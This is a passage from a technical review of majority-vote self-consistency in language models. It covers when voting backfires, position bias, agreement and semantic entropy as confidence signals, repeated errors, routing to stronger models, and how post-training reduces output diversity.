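| 3 | 89.6 | 21.6 | 69.2 |
| 5 | 94.2 | 16.3 | 70.8 |
| 9 | 98.0 | 9.9 | 71.6 |
| 41 | 100.0 | 0.4 | 70.1 |

As the number of samples grows, the vote's accuracy approaches 70%, because it gets every easy question right and every hard one wrong. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling. It equals the share of questions on which the model's most common answer (the mode) is correct, and it doesn't depend on the number of samples.

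A sample is wrong 35% of the time overall, but if the first sample on a randomly chosen question is wrong, the second is wrong 50% of the time. A calculation that used only the 65% score and treated samples as independent across the whole test would ignore this dependence and give a 41-sample vote about a 98% chance of being right.

Accuracy on the whole test peaks at nine samples and then falls. The right answer leads by 60 points on easy questions, and the wrong answer leads by 40 on hard ones. Because the lead is larger on easy questions, the vote needs fewer samples to settle on an answer there. By nine samples, accuracy on easy questions has almost stopped rising, but accuracy on hard questions is still falling.

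The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a condition that rules out such a decline. The chance of being right must be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by that amount. Our test does not meet this condition, because accuracy on the 30 hard questions is 20 points below one half and no question is exactly 20 points above. A weaker model would meet it. If the model answered the hard questions correctly only 20% of the time, they would be 30 points below one half, and they would be outnumbered by the 70 easy questions, which are 30 points above. Accuracy would then start lower, at 62%, and rise steadily towards 70%.

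The result also depends heavily on whether the wrong samples agree on one answer. If the wrong samples on each hard question were spread evenly over ten different answers, each would get 7% of the samples, and the right answer would lead with 30%. A large vote would then approach 100% accuracy on the whole test. The average accuracy of a single sample would still be 65%, so we can't tell from that figure alone whether voting will help.

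### Votes on hard science questions

Utkarsh Bahuguna measured how often voting lowers accuracy in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, first released in August 2026. The test set was GPQA Diamond, which has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options. Bahuguna drew 64 samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 from two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. A question counted as a "backfire" if a 64-sample vote had a lower expected accuracy than a single sample.

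| Measure | Qwen2.5-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with one sample | 34.2 | 27.3 |
| Accuracy with a 64-sample vote | 36.9 | 31.3 |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6 | 65.7 |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but slightly raised the average, because the gains were larger than the losses. Accuracy can fall by only 5 points on a question that the model gets right 5% of the time, but it can rise by 55 points on one that the model gets right 45% of the time, if the right answer is the most common answer. The largest gains were 66 points for one model and 70 for the other, while the largest losses were 47 and 46.

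The high backfire rates are close to what one would expect from models this weak. Qwen's vote was wrong on about 63% of the questions, and voting lowers accuracy on all of those except the ones the model never gets right. Average accuracy, which rose, matters more to someone deciding whether to vote on a whole test. The backfire rate matters more to someone who relies on the answer to one hard question and assumes that a vote can only help.

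Bahuguna formed the hypothesis from 47 of the questions. To avoid fitting it to the data, Bahuguna recorded a prediction before analysing the other 151 that voting would backfire on at least a third of them. The backfire rates were 60.3% and 65.6%. On this harder subset, Qwen averaged 31.8% with both one sample and a 64-sample vote. Over all 198 questions, the 95% interval for Qwen's backfire rate runs from 49.5% to 63.6%, which barely includes rates below half.

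### Three signals for when to skip the vote

One natural remedy is to vote only on questions where voting helps. Using the correct answers, Bahuguna chose the best number of samples for each question, from 1 to 64, and reached 48.6% with Qwen and 44.0% with Llama. These figures are too high because Bahuguna used the same samples to choose the number and to calculate the score. Bahuguna estimates the realistic gain over a single sample at 10 to 14 points. Achieving any of this gain without knowing the answers is difficult, and three signals failed to help.

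One rule used agreement among the first eight samples. If at least six gave the same answer, the rule accepted it, and otherwise it held the full 64-sample vote. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of taking 64 samples on every question, and it used only 40 to 46 on average. The lack of improvement in accuracy is unsurprising, since the rule returns the winner of a vote either way. If six of eight samples agree on a wrong answer, a vote of 64 will usually return it too.

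Agreement was also a poor predictor of whether the most common answer was correct. When at least 75% of Qwen's samples agreed, that answer was correct 52.5% of the time. For Llama the figure was 28.6%, slightly lower than the 30.4% when fewer than half the samples agreed. Bahuguna calls this failure unexplained. Llama's high-agreement group held only 35 questions, so the reversal could easily be chance.

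Another signal was entropy, which is low when a model puts nearly all its probability on one token and high when it spreads the probability over many. Bahuguna averaged entropy over the whole reasoning path, which had about 600 tokens, only one of which was the answer. The average was 0.2232 with the answer token and 0.2237 without it, so the signal measured how predictable the reasoning text was. The entropy rule, which also chose between a small vote and a large one, changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points.

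Bahuguna drew 12,672 new samples from Qwen and measured the margin at the answer token, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of its closest rival. A vote could give samples with wrong answers less weight if their margins were smaller. But even samples that disagreed with the most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one in favour of the letter they chose. Bahuguna infers that the reasoning has already fixed the answer by the time the model writes the letter.

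Across the whole test, the margin carried a little information, exceeding 10 for 82.0% of right answers and 76.2% of wrong ones. But a vote has to choose among samples for the same question, and among those Bahuguna found no reliable difference in margin between right and wrong answers. Bahuguna did not build a voting rule on the margin, so a cleverer use of it remains possible.

The study covers one test, with wrong options written to be plausible, and two small models that were not trained for long reasoning. Llama's 27.3% is barely better than guessing. Bahuguna tried to add three reasoning models, but one was unavailable and the other two often ran out of tokens before answering.

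*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) looks for the same pattern in other models, including GPT-4.1-mini, and sorts the questions into five groups by how often the model gets them right. Voting helped on easy questions and was neutral or harmful on hard ones. On the hardest 39 GPQA questions, for example, GPT-4.1-mini was right about 24% of the time, and voting lowered its accuracy by only one percentage point, with an interval from a four-point loss to a two-point gain.

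### Votes on long inputs

A long input can make samples fail together even when the question is simple. Many models have a position bias, a tendency to rely on some parts of the input and neglect others. The model generates every sample from the same documents in the same order, so the bias affects all of them.

Byerly and Khashabi (2026), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested eight models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, and six Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The tasks included summarising government reports and answering questions about stories and scientific articles, with inputs averaging about 3,600 to 18,400 words. They drew eight samples at a temperature of 1.0 and compared the answer selected by self-consistency with the answer from greedy decoding. Self-consistency significantly improved results in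 only three of the 56 combinations of model and dataset.

Much of this is weaker evidence against voting than it looks, because only the results on QuALITY, a multiple-choice test, came from a majority vote. On the other datasets, GPT-4o picked the most consistent of the eight responses, as in universal self-consistency. That response was still a single sample drawn at a high temperature, which may explain some of the loss against greedy decoding. Llama 3.1 8B's score fell from 47.1 to 32.0 on questions about scientific articles, a drop that Byerly and Khashabi attribute to poor instruction following.

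On QuALITY, where the vote was genuine, none of the eight models gained significantly. GPT-4o lost between 0.3 and 1.7 points, and Llama 3.1 8B lost between 4.3 and 7.8. But the models had to answer with a letter and no explanation, so they wrote no reasoning paths that could vary. Wang and colleagues had already found that voting added little when their model wrote bare equations instead of sentences.

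The controlled experiments on position are more informative. Byerly and Khashabi paired each of 2,655 real search queries with 10, 20 or 30 documents, only one of which held the answer, and moved that document to different places in the input. With 30 documents, Qwen2.5-7B was about 15 points less accurate when the answer was in the middle than when it was near either end. Input length alone would not produce this difference.

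In a second task, the models had to identify the document that contained the answer. When there were 30 documents and the right one came last, all eight samples missed it in nearly 60% of cases, so no voting method could have recovered it. Doubling the samples from 8 to 16 raised question-answering scores by less than one point and made document identification worse.

Byerly and Khashabi conclude that self-consistency amplifies position bias. Their results clearly show that samples share position errors and that drawing more samples doesn't remove them. The evidence that voting makes the bias worse is less convincing. In the document task, the largest losses from self-consistency, 20 to 25%, came when the right document was near the start of a long input, where the models were most accurate. Voting should do the least harm there if it amplifies the models' leading answers. Sampling at a high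 temperature, or GPT-4o's choice among the responses, may explain part of the loss.

One of Byerly and Khashabi's examples has a similar weakness. The question was who wrote the first declaration of human rights, and the expected answer was Cyrus, from the last of 20 documents, which described an ancient Persian cylinder. Seven of the eight sampled answers were John Peters Humphrey, who drafted the United Nations declaration and appeared in the first document, and the eighth was the French declaration of 1789. Byerly and Khashabi blame position bias, but Humphrey is a reasonable guess regardless of position, and most of the answers might well have been the same with the documents in reverse order.

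The experiments used models from 2024, and the position tests covered at most 30 documents, or roughly 5,000 to 10,000 tokens. Byerly and Khashabi suggest voting methods that take position into account, but leave them to future work. A simple version would shuffle the documents before each sample, so that errors that depend on position might cancel out.

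## Using the agreement rate as a confidence score

A majority vote returns an answer even when the leading answer has only three votes out of ten. Many systems therefore use the agreement rate as a confidence score. The system accepts the answer if the rate is above a chosen threshold. Otherwise, it abstains, passes the question to a person, or calls a stronger model. This is safe only if wrong answers rarely reach the threshold.

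A stricter threshold usually leaves fewer errors among the accepted answers but more questions unanswered. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) sets the threshold using a calibration set of questions with known answers. For each possible threshold, the method counts the errors among the accepted answers and computes an upper limit on the true error rate. It then chooses the most lenient threshold whose upper limit meets the target error rate.

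The upper confidence limit on the error rate can be well above the observed rate. If 4 of 100 accepted answers are wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence. Even with no errors, it takes 59 accepted answers to bring the limit below 5%. The guarantee covers only questions like those in the calibration set. If unanimous answers are often wrong, there may be no agreement threshold that meets the target error rate.

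### Semantic entropy

Potsawee Manakul and colleagues (2023) introduced SelfCheckGPT, an early method for scoring a free-form response by how well it agrees with further samples. The method relies on the idea that repeated responses tend to diverge when the model is hallucinating, or producing plausible but false statements (*Consistency Is the Key*, 2025).

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, compute it in four steps.

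1. Sample $M$ answers to the question. They used ten, at a temperature of 1.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question, so that if either is true, the other must be true as well. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Estimate the probability $p_c$ of each group $c$. The full method adds up the model's probabilities for the answers in the group and rescales the totals to sum to 1. A simpler "discrete" version uses the group's share of the samples, which requires no access to the model's probabilities, and it performed about as well.
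4. Compute the entropy over the groups:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

The entropy is zero if all the answers are in one group and reaches its maximum, $\ln M$, if every answer is in its own group.

One of their example questions asks for the target of sotorasib, a cancer drug. The correct answer is a mutant protein called KRAS G12C, but a model sometimes names a different mutant, G12D. Suppose that six of ten sampled answers name G12C in various wordings, three name G12D, and one names another protein altogether. The discrete version gives

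$$H = -(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.90$$

The maximum for ten answers is 2.30. A system with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold the answer, even though the largest group is right.

Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, because a one-way test would also group a vague answer with a precise one. "It targets KRAS G12C" entails "It targets a KRAS mutant", but the reverse does not hold, so the two go into separate groups.

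Entropy and the agreement rate can also rank questions differently. Suppose ten answers to one question split 6 to 4, and ten answers to another split 6, 1, 1, 1 and 1. The agreement rate is 60% for both, but the entropy is 0.67 for the first and 1.23 for the second. The second question is more uncertain by entropy, although its leading answer is much more likely to win the vote if more answers are sampled.

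Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and five sets of questions, including trivia, biology and arithmetic. Its average AUROC over the 30 combinations of model and question set was 0.790. Entropy over the exact wording, which counts every paraphrase as a different answer, scored 0.691, and asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.698.

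They also applied it to longer texts, using 21 short biographies written by GPT-4. A program split the biographies into 150 factual claims and, for each claim, wrote questions that it would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. Each claim's score was the entropy over these answers and the original claim. These scores separated true claims from false ones better than asking GPT-4 directly whether each claim was likely to be true.

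The grouping step can separate answers that agree. In one of their examples, a model dated the launch of a television service to 1998 in one sample and to 1 October 1998 in the others. The method put these in different groups and reported disagreement, although the answers differed only in precision. Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, describe a worse case. Several samples correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia but added different invented details, and the entropy was close to its maximum. They fixed this by extracting a short answer from each sample before grouping.

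A more basic limit is that Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to detect confabulations, their term for wrong answers that change with the random seed. They explicitly exclude errors that a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, which targets such misconceptions.

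### How often high agreement is right

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested the agreement rate on a large scale. As an assignment for a graduate computer science course, 53 people sampled answers from three of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models at a temperature of 1.0. They drew 50 samples per question in each condition, 265,000 in total. The 394 questions came from GPQA Diamond and from AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Different people often had the same questions, so Ding could check whether an error recurred with another person's prompt.

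Each runner made one of three comparisons: the small GPT-4.1-nano against the medium GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-mini with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, or GPT-4.1-mini against the full GPT-4.1. Each comparison had two conditions and two tests, giving twelve sets of results. In all twelve, questions with higher agreement were more likely to have a correct majority answer, but the rank correlation was only 0.20 to 0.59.

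The correlation was higher on AIME than on GPQA in every condition. One likely reason is that wrong answers can be spread across a thousand numbers on AIME but only three options on GPQA.

The table gives the GPQA results for a threshold of 80% agreement. The last column is calculated from Ding's rounded figures and is not reported in the paper.

| Model and prompt | Correct, all questions (%) | Questions at or above 80% agreement (%) | Correct at or above 80% agreement (%) | Likelihood ratio |
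|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 40 | 50 | 50 | 1.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, first comparison | 51 | 67 | 57 | 1.3 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, second comparison | 52 | 59 | 61 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with chain of thought | 58 | 59 | 72 | 1.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, third comparison | 52 | 62 | 64 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 | 77 | 52 | 1.2 |

When at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was correct 52% of the time, compared with 48% overall. High agreement therefore multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only about 1.2. About 83% of the correct answers reached the 80% threshold, but so did about 71% of the wrong ones. For GPT-4.1-mini with chain of thought, high agreement raised the share of correct answers from 58% to 72%, multiplying the odds by about 1.9.

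Both ratios are rough. Ding's 95% interval for GPT-4.1's error rate at high agreement runs from 40% to 56%. If the model's overall accuracy is held at 48%, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.9 to 1.6, so passing this threshold may have given the user no information about whether an answer was correct. The three rows for GPT-4.1-mini without chain of thought range from 1.3 to 1.6, though they are supposed to be the same model.

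The gap between 1.2 and 1.9 also reflects more than the difference between models, because nobody ran GPT-4.1 with a chain-of-thought prompt. On the same questions without chain of thought, the ratio was 1.6 for GPT-4.1-mini and 1.2 for GPT-4.1. The rank correlation was also 0.18 lower for GPT-4.1, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.31. Ding attributes this to GPT-4.1's high average agreement rate of 89%, which left little room for right answers to have higher agreement than wrong ones.

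Chain of thought raised the ratio for GPT-4.1-mini from 1.4 to 1.9. It clearly made individual samples more accurate, by about 7 points on both GPQA and AIME, but its effect on the correlation between agreement and correctness was borderline on GPQA and absent on AIME.

These models are no longer current. Ding can't say exactly which versions the runners used, because nobody recorded the versions or the dates of the runs, and neither can be recovered. The runners also wrote their own prompts and may have shared code.

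To address the missing versions, Ding ran a smaller comparison in May 2026 with the April 2025 versions of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, using one fixed prompt, 48 GPQA questions and 20 samples per question. Both models got 48% right, but the average agreement rate was again 89% for GPT-4.1 and 82% for GPT-4.1-mini. So a change of version does not seem to explain why the larger model's answers agreed more often without being more accurate. The correlation between agreement and correctness was 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for GPT-4.1-mini, but 48 questions are far too few to establish a difference this small.

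### Agreement on a letter

On a multiple-choice test, samples can agree on the position of an option rather than its content. Ding checked this with 48 GPQA questions, drawing 50 samples for each of three option orders, the original and two random ones. If the agreement reflected the content of the options, the majority answer should have been the same option in every order. This happened on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1-mini and 56% for GPT-4.1.

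Both models also chose the letter D only about 15% of the time, whichever option it labeled, compared with 25% for an even spread. Accuracy fell from 50% to 29% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 46% to 39% for GPT-4.1, although the intervals overlap.

The drop is odd because shuffling the options should not make the questions harder on average. The original order may have happened to suit the models' biases, or the models may have seen the questions in that order during training. Either way, agreement among fifty samples can overstate how settled the answer is when the options stay in one fixed order. Shuffling them before every sample would give less weight to agreement on a letter.

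### The same test on Claude models

Ding repeated part of the study with three Claude models from Anthropic, drawing ten samples for each of 48 GPQA questions. The largest, Opus 4.7, reached 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The medium-sized Sonnet 4.6 had a 20% error rate at high agreement. The same calculation as before gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3 for Opus and 2.3 for Sonnet.

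Ding interprets this as a repeat of the GPT-4.1 pattern, in which the largest model agrees with itself most but isn't the most accurate. The evidence that Opus isn't the most accurate is thin, since it got 58% right and Sonnet 63%, a difference of two questions. Ding also couldn't control the temperature, and these models reason internally even when the prompt asks for a direct answer. Opus's high agreement is clear enough, but its apparent disadvantage in accuracy could easily disappear with more questions.

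The Claude results also suggest that a second model is an imperfect check, because it can make the same mistakes as the first. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, missed 15 of the same questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, when chance would have produced about five matches. Some of these matches may reflect faults in the test, since Ding found a few GPQA questions that looked ambiguous or had the wrong answer listed. Such questions make confident errors look more common than they are.

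### Agreement compared with stated confidence

Asking a model how sure it is gives a confidence score with less computation than measuring agreement among repeated samples. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the two methods on Qwen2.5 models with up to 7 billion parameters, using ten samples to measure agreement. They also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activations before the model starts to answer.

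To compare the three, they used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a confidence score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better. The score improves with good calibration and with high resolution, which measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level differs from the average. The models were right on 28% of the questions, so a forecaster who said "28%" every time would be perfectly calibrated but have zero resolution.

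| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Agreement had the worst calibration error but the best Brier score, because it separated right answers from wrong ones about twice as well as stated confidence did. Stated confidence looked well calibrated mainly because it stayed close to the average after Ghosh and colleagues adjusted it to match past accuracy. The raw statements were not very informative, since the models gave 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases when the prompt asked for a number from 0 to 100. Asking for a verbal label or a choice between answering and passing gave scores that barely correlated with those numbers.

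The advantage of agreement over stated confidence is less certain on harder questions. Ding compared the two for GPT-4.1-mini on 50 GPQA questions. Agreement had a correlation of 0.31 with correctness and stated confidence had 0.21, but the intervals were wide and overlapped.

### Errors that repeat

Self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in every sample, are the hardest case for any agreement score. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on these errors and 0.88 on inconsistent ones. That gap was typical of the four models and two sets of questions Tan and colleagues tested, where AUROCs ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors and from 0.82 to 0.92 on inconsistent ones.

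Darshan and colleagues (2026), in *The Detectability Gap*, point out that this kind of result is partly circular, because agreement is used both to sort the errors and to detect them. They found the same gap in their own data, from four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three samples per question. The measure that sorted the errors was almost perfectly correlated with the one that detected them.

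They then kept the groups fixed but changed the detector to measure the variety of words or meanings in the whole responses rather than in the extracted answers. The gap in AUROC shrank from 0.35–0.46 to 0.08–0.29. This test is still not fully independent, because responses with the same answer tend to share words.

In a stricter test, Darshan and colleagues trained a detector on how a single response took shape, with no information about the other samples. They used two diffusion language models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in all parts of a text over many steps instead of writing from left to right. For LLaDA, the detector's AUROC was 0.09 to 0.12 lower on repeated errors than on varying ones. For Dream, the gap was significant on only one of three datasets. Repeated errors therefore seem harder to detect, but by much less than the raw agreement figures suggest. The detector still did better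 than chance on them, with an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.79.

Repeated, or self-consistent, errors also matter more as models improve. Tan and colleagues counted self-consistent and inconsistent errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but their self-consistent errors stayed about as frequent or rose slightly. An agreement check therefore misses a larger share of the errors that remain in larger models.

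*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) partly supports this trend. On trivia questions, the best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.81 for Llama 3 8B but only about 0.65 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The order was reversed on PopQA, with 0.67 for Llama and nearly 0.8 for the two larger models, so model size alone doesn't determine how useful agreement is.

The worst results came from 500 questions that have no answer. The best agreement score had an AUROC of 0.499 for both GPT-4o and Gemini, no better than chance. Chauhan attributes this to models confidently inventing an answer and repeating it every time. Token probabilities and a second model acting as judge did hardly any better. Chauhan recommends screening out such questions before the model answers them, instead of scoring the answers afterwards.

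### A probe that uses a second model

As a different remedy, Tan and colleagues proposed using a second model, which might help detect errors that the first model repeats. They noticed that models often repeat different errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%.

Their detector starts with a probe that reads the first model's activations at the end of its answer and gives an error score $s_1$. They then feed the question and the same answer into a second model, which does not write anything, and train another probe on its activations to give a score $s_2$. The combined score is

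$$s = (1 - \lambda)\, s_1 + \lambda\, s_2$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight that works best on a separate set of questions. Reading one answer takes a single pass through the second model, which is much cheaper than drawing ten new samples.

When Tan and colleagues trained and tested the probes on the same kind of question, the AUROC on self-consistent errors was between 0.75 and 0.86 with the first model's probe alone, and between 0.81 and 0.93 with both probes. When they trained the probes on science questions and tested them on trivia, or the reverse, adding the second probe raised the AUROC more, though the scores were lower overall.

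It is unclear how much of the gain comes from combining two views. In one test with answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the best weight for the second probe was 0.85 when the second model was Llama 3.1 70B and 1.00 when it was Qwen2.5-72B. A weight of 1.00 means the first model's activations contributed nothing, so the improvement came from using a much larger model. But a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also raised the AUROC, from 0.825 to 0.845, even though its probe alone was slightly worse than the first model's.

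Unlike a simple agreement check, the method requires questions with known answers for training and access to the internal activations of both models, which companies with closed models don't usually provide.

### Passing hard questions to a stronger model

Instead of abstaining, a system can answer easy questions with a small model and pass the rest to a larger one. Pishehvar and colleagues tried this on 250 GSM8K problems with Google's 1-billion- and 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models. They drew ten samples from the small model and passed the problem to the larger one if the semantic entropy was high.

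The small model alone got 37.2% of problems right and the large one 48.4%. Sending the 56% of problems with the highest entropy to the large model gave 52.8% accuracy, compared with 43.5% for sending the same number at random. The entropy-based combination beat the large model alone because the small model was sometimes right where the large one was wrong.

Unfortunately, it also cost more than using the large model for everything. If the router draws $k$ samples from the small model, passes on a share $r$ of the questions, and pays $\gamma$ times as much for an answer from the large model, the cost per question in units of one small-model answer is

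$$k + r\gamma$$

If the router draws ten samples and sends 56% of questions to a large model that costs 12 times as much as the small one, the total cost is 16.7 units, compared with 12 for always using the large model. Pishehvar and colleagues later found that five samples detected the small model's errors as well as ten did. With five samples, some versions of the router cost between 9.8 and 11.6 units and were at least as accurate as the large model.

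The accuracy figures are somewhat suspect, because 48.4% on GSM8K is very low for a model with 12 billion parameters. Pishehvar and colleagues limited each response to 256 tokens. As in Mehta's experiment, some of the errors may therefore be solutions that were cut off before the final answer. These would end in many different numbers, which would make the small model's errors unusually easy to detect.

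Their most useful contribution is a control that compares semantic entropy with a simple measure of problem difficulty. On a set of artificial arithmetic problems, semantic entropy predicted the small model's errors with an AUROC of 0.83 in one run and 0.87 in another. A rule that only counted the digits and operations in the problem scored 0.84 and 0.83, so the ten samples added little information beyond what was in the question. On GSM8K, the samples were more informative: semantic entropy scored 0.87, while a comparable measure of difficulty scored only 0.65.

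Disagreement in the small model also doesn't show whether the large model will do better. On GSM8K, entropy was noticeably worse at predicting whether the large model would fix an error (AUROC 0.73) than at predicting whether the small model had made one.

Ding's routing experiment shows how this can go wrong. Passing low-agreement questions from smaller to larger GPT-4.1 models gave at most 36% accuracy, while using GPT-4.1-mini for everything gave 40%. The full GPT-4.1 got only 33%, so sending it the hard questions did more harm than good. (Ding labels these as GPQA results, but they look like averages over GPQA and AIME.)

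### Agents and newer models

Newer models often work as agents, which take a series of actions with software tools before giving a result. For agents, the agreement rate depends heavily on what one compares. *DFAH-Bench* (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times each on 100 financial compliance and data-management cases in July 2026.

| What had to match | GPT-5.6 Terra (%) | Claude Sonnet 5 (%) |
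|---|---|---|
| Final decision | 95.1 | 94.2 |
| Tools used, in order | 69.4 | 66.9 |
| Tools used and the inputs to them | 51.5 | 45.0 |

Three runs that all differ still score 33% on this measure, so the bottom row is close to the minimum. Some of the variation is harmless. In one case, all three runs used the same four tools in the same order and referred the case to a person, but each worded the reason differently. Checking only the final decision would miss both this kind of difference and more serious ones.

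More consistent models can also make more mistakes. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to produce something with a given property and then judge whether the result had it. The models that more often accepted their own work also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. This kind of consistency differs from agreement between samples, and a pattern across ten models could have many causes, but the finding gives no reason to prefer a model because it is consistent.

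The most recent evidence comes from materials science. In *IRIS*, Manna, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) built an agent system that runs crystal simulations. They gave nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, 53 recorded failures with a list of possible fixes for each. The models chose the right fix in 72% to 91% of decisions. Eleven of the failures were decoys for which the correct response was to stop, and the models made nearly all their harmful choices on these.

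The harmful choices followed three patterns, and Manna and colleagues traced each to a listed fix that did not address the failure. More samples are unlikely to remove such an error, because every sample starts from the same misleading list. Manna and colleagues instead wrote code that removed the unsuitable fixes and stopped the run if no fixes remained. Two of the models had averaged 3.2 and 1.0 harmful choices on the eleven decoys, and they made none with the shorter lists.

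## Why samples and models agree on the same wrong answer

A misleading list of options can make every sample fail the same way, but the causes of most repeated errors are less obvious. A model may have learned a mistake from its training data, or later training may have narrowed the range of answers it gives. A long reasoning path may commit the model to one answer early. Multiple-choice tests offer few wrong options, so wrong answers are more likely to match. Different models can share all of these problems because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. The causes overlap, and experiments rarely change one while holding the others fixed.

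### Training data and post-training

Developers train a base model on a huge body of text, then turn it into an assistant through post-training. Post-training usually begins with fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example responses. Preference optimisation then makes preferred responses more likely, and reinforcement learning rewards correct or useful outputs.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model whose developers publish a copy after each training stage. They drew 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks and measured how much the final answers differed in meaning. After fine-tuning, answers from the "Think" version, which reasons before answering, varied 62% less than the base model's. Its 2.3 million fine-tuning examples came from only two other models. The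 "Instruct" version started from this less varied Think model but was fine-tuned on examples from more sources, and its answers then varied 38% less than the base model's.

Preference optimisation then removed another 23% from Instruct but only 4% from Think, and the finished models kept 34% and 38% of the original variety, respectively. The mix of training data therefore seems to affect when the variety disappears more than how much is left. The comparison is not a clean test of the data, because the Instruct examples left out reasoning and added calls to software tools.

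Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct responses, 57% to 64% of the drop in variety remained on mathematics, but less than 10% remained on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks.

On GSM8K, a vote over 16 responses added 24 points to the base model's accuracy and 0.4 to Think's. Much of that gap arises because the base model started at 56% and Think at 93%, but the vote also removed over half of the base model's errors and only about 6% of Think's. A fairer comparison is between a version trained only with reinforcement learning and the Think model with its reasoning suppressed, which were both right about 49% of the time on algebra problems. Voting added 15 points for the first and 7 for the second, and the first version's correct answers were twice as varied.

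Reinforcement learning can also make a model's reasoning less varied. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) collected about 20,000 correct solutions to 235 AIME questions and merged steps with the same meaning into a tree of different ways to continue. At each branch, they measured the entropy of a model's choice between continuations, which is lower when the model favors one more strongly. An even split between two continuations has an entropy of 0.69, and a 90–10 split has 0.33. Models trained with reinforcement learning on checkable answers had lower entropy than models that had only imitated a stronger model's solutions. They more strongly favored particular mathematical approaches as well as particular wordings.

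The same training made models better at recovering from distracting steps, so the narrowing isn't simply a defect. The experiment can't measure whether wrong answers coincide more often, because the tree holds only correct solutions. The effect of reinforcement learning also seems to depend on the training before it. In the Olmo models, it slightly increased the variety of Think's answers, and versions trained with it directly from the base model kept 93% of their variety.

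### Reasoning on and off in the same model

A reasoning model and an ordinary one usually differ in size, data and training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Asaad Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (September 2026) avoids this problem by using Qwen3, an open model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. The models still wrote out some working with reasoning off, using about 1,400 tokens per problem, compared with 6,300 with it on.

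Althoubi tested eight models, counting Qwen3 with reasoning on and with reasoning off as separate models. Four were Qwen3 models with 8 or 32 billion parameters, two were Olmo models that reason, and two were Gemma models that don't. Each model answered 1,171 problems eight times at a temperature of 0.6, for a total of 74,944 samples. The problems came from five benchmarks. MATH-500, AIME and AMC (another mathematics competition) ask for a number, while GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro are multiple-choice, with four and ten options respectively.

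The main measure is the collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random from the samples, coincide. If $n$ samples are wrong and $n_a$ of them give the wrong answer $a$, the index is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a - 1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 30, and eight samples give 30, 30, 24, 24, 24, 24, 18 and 36. Six are wrong, and four of those agree on 24, so the index is (4 × 3)/(6 × 5), or 0.4. The vote returns 24. If the six wrong answers had all been different, the index would have been 0 and the correct answer would have won with only two votes.

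| Benchmark | 8B, reasoning off | 8B, reasoning on | 32B, reasoning off | 32B, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
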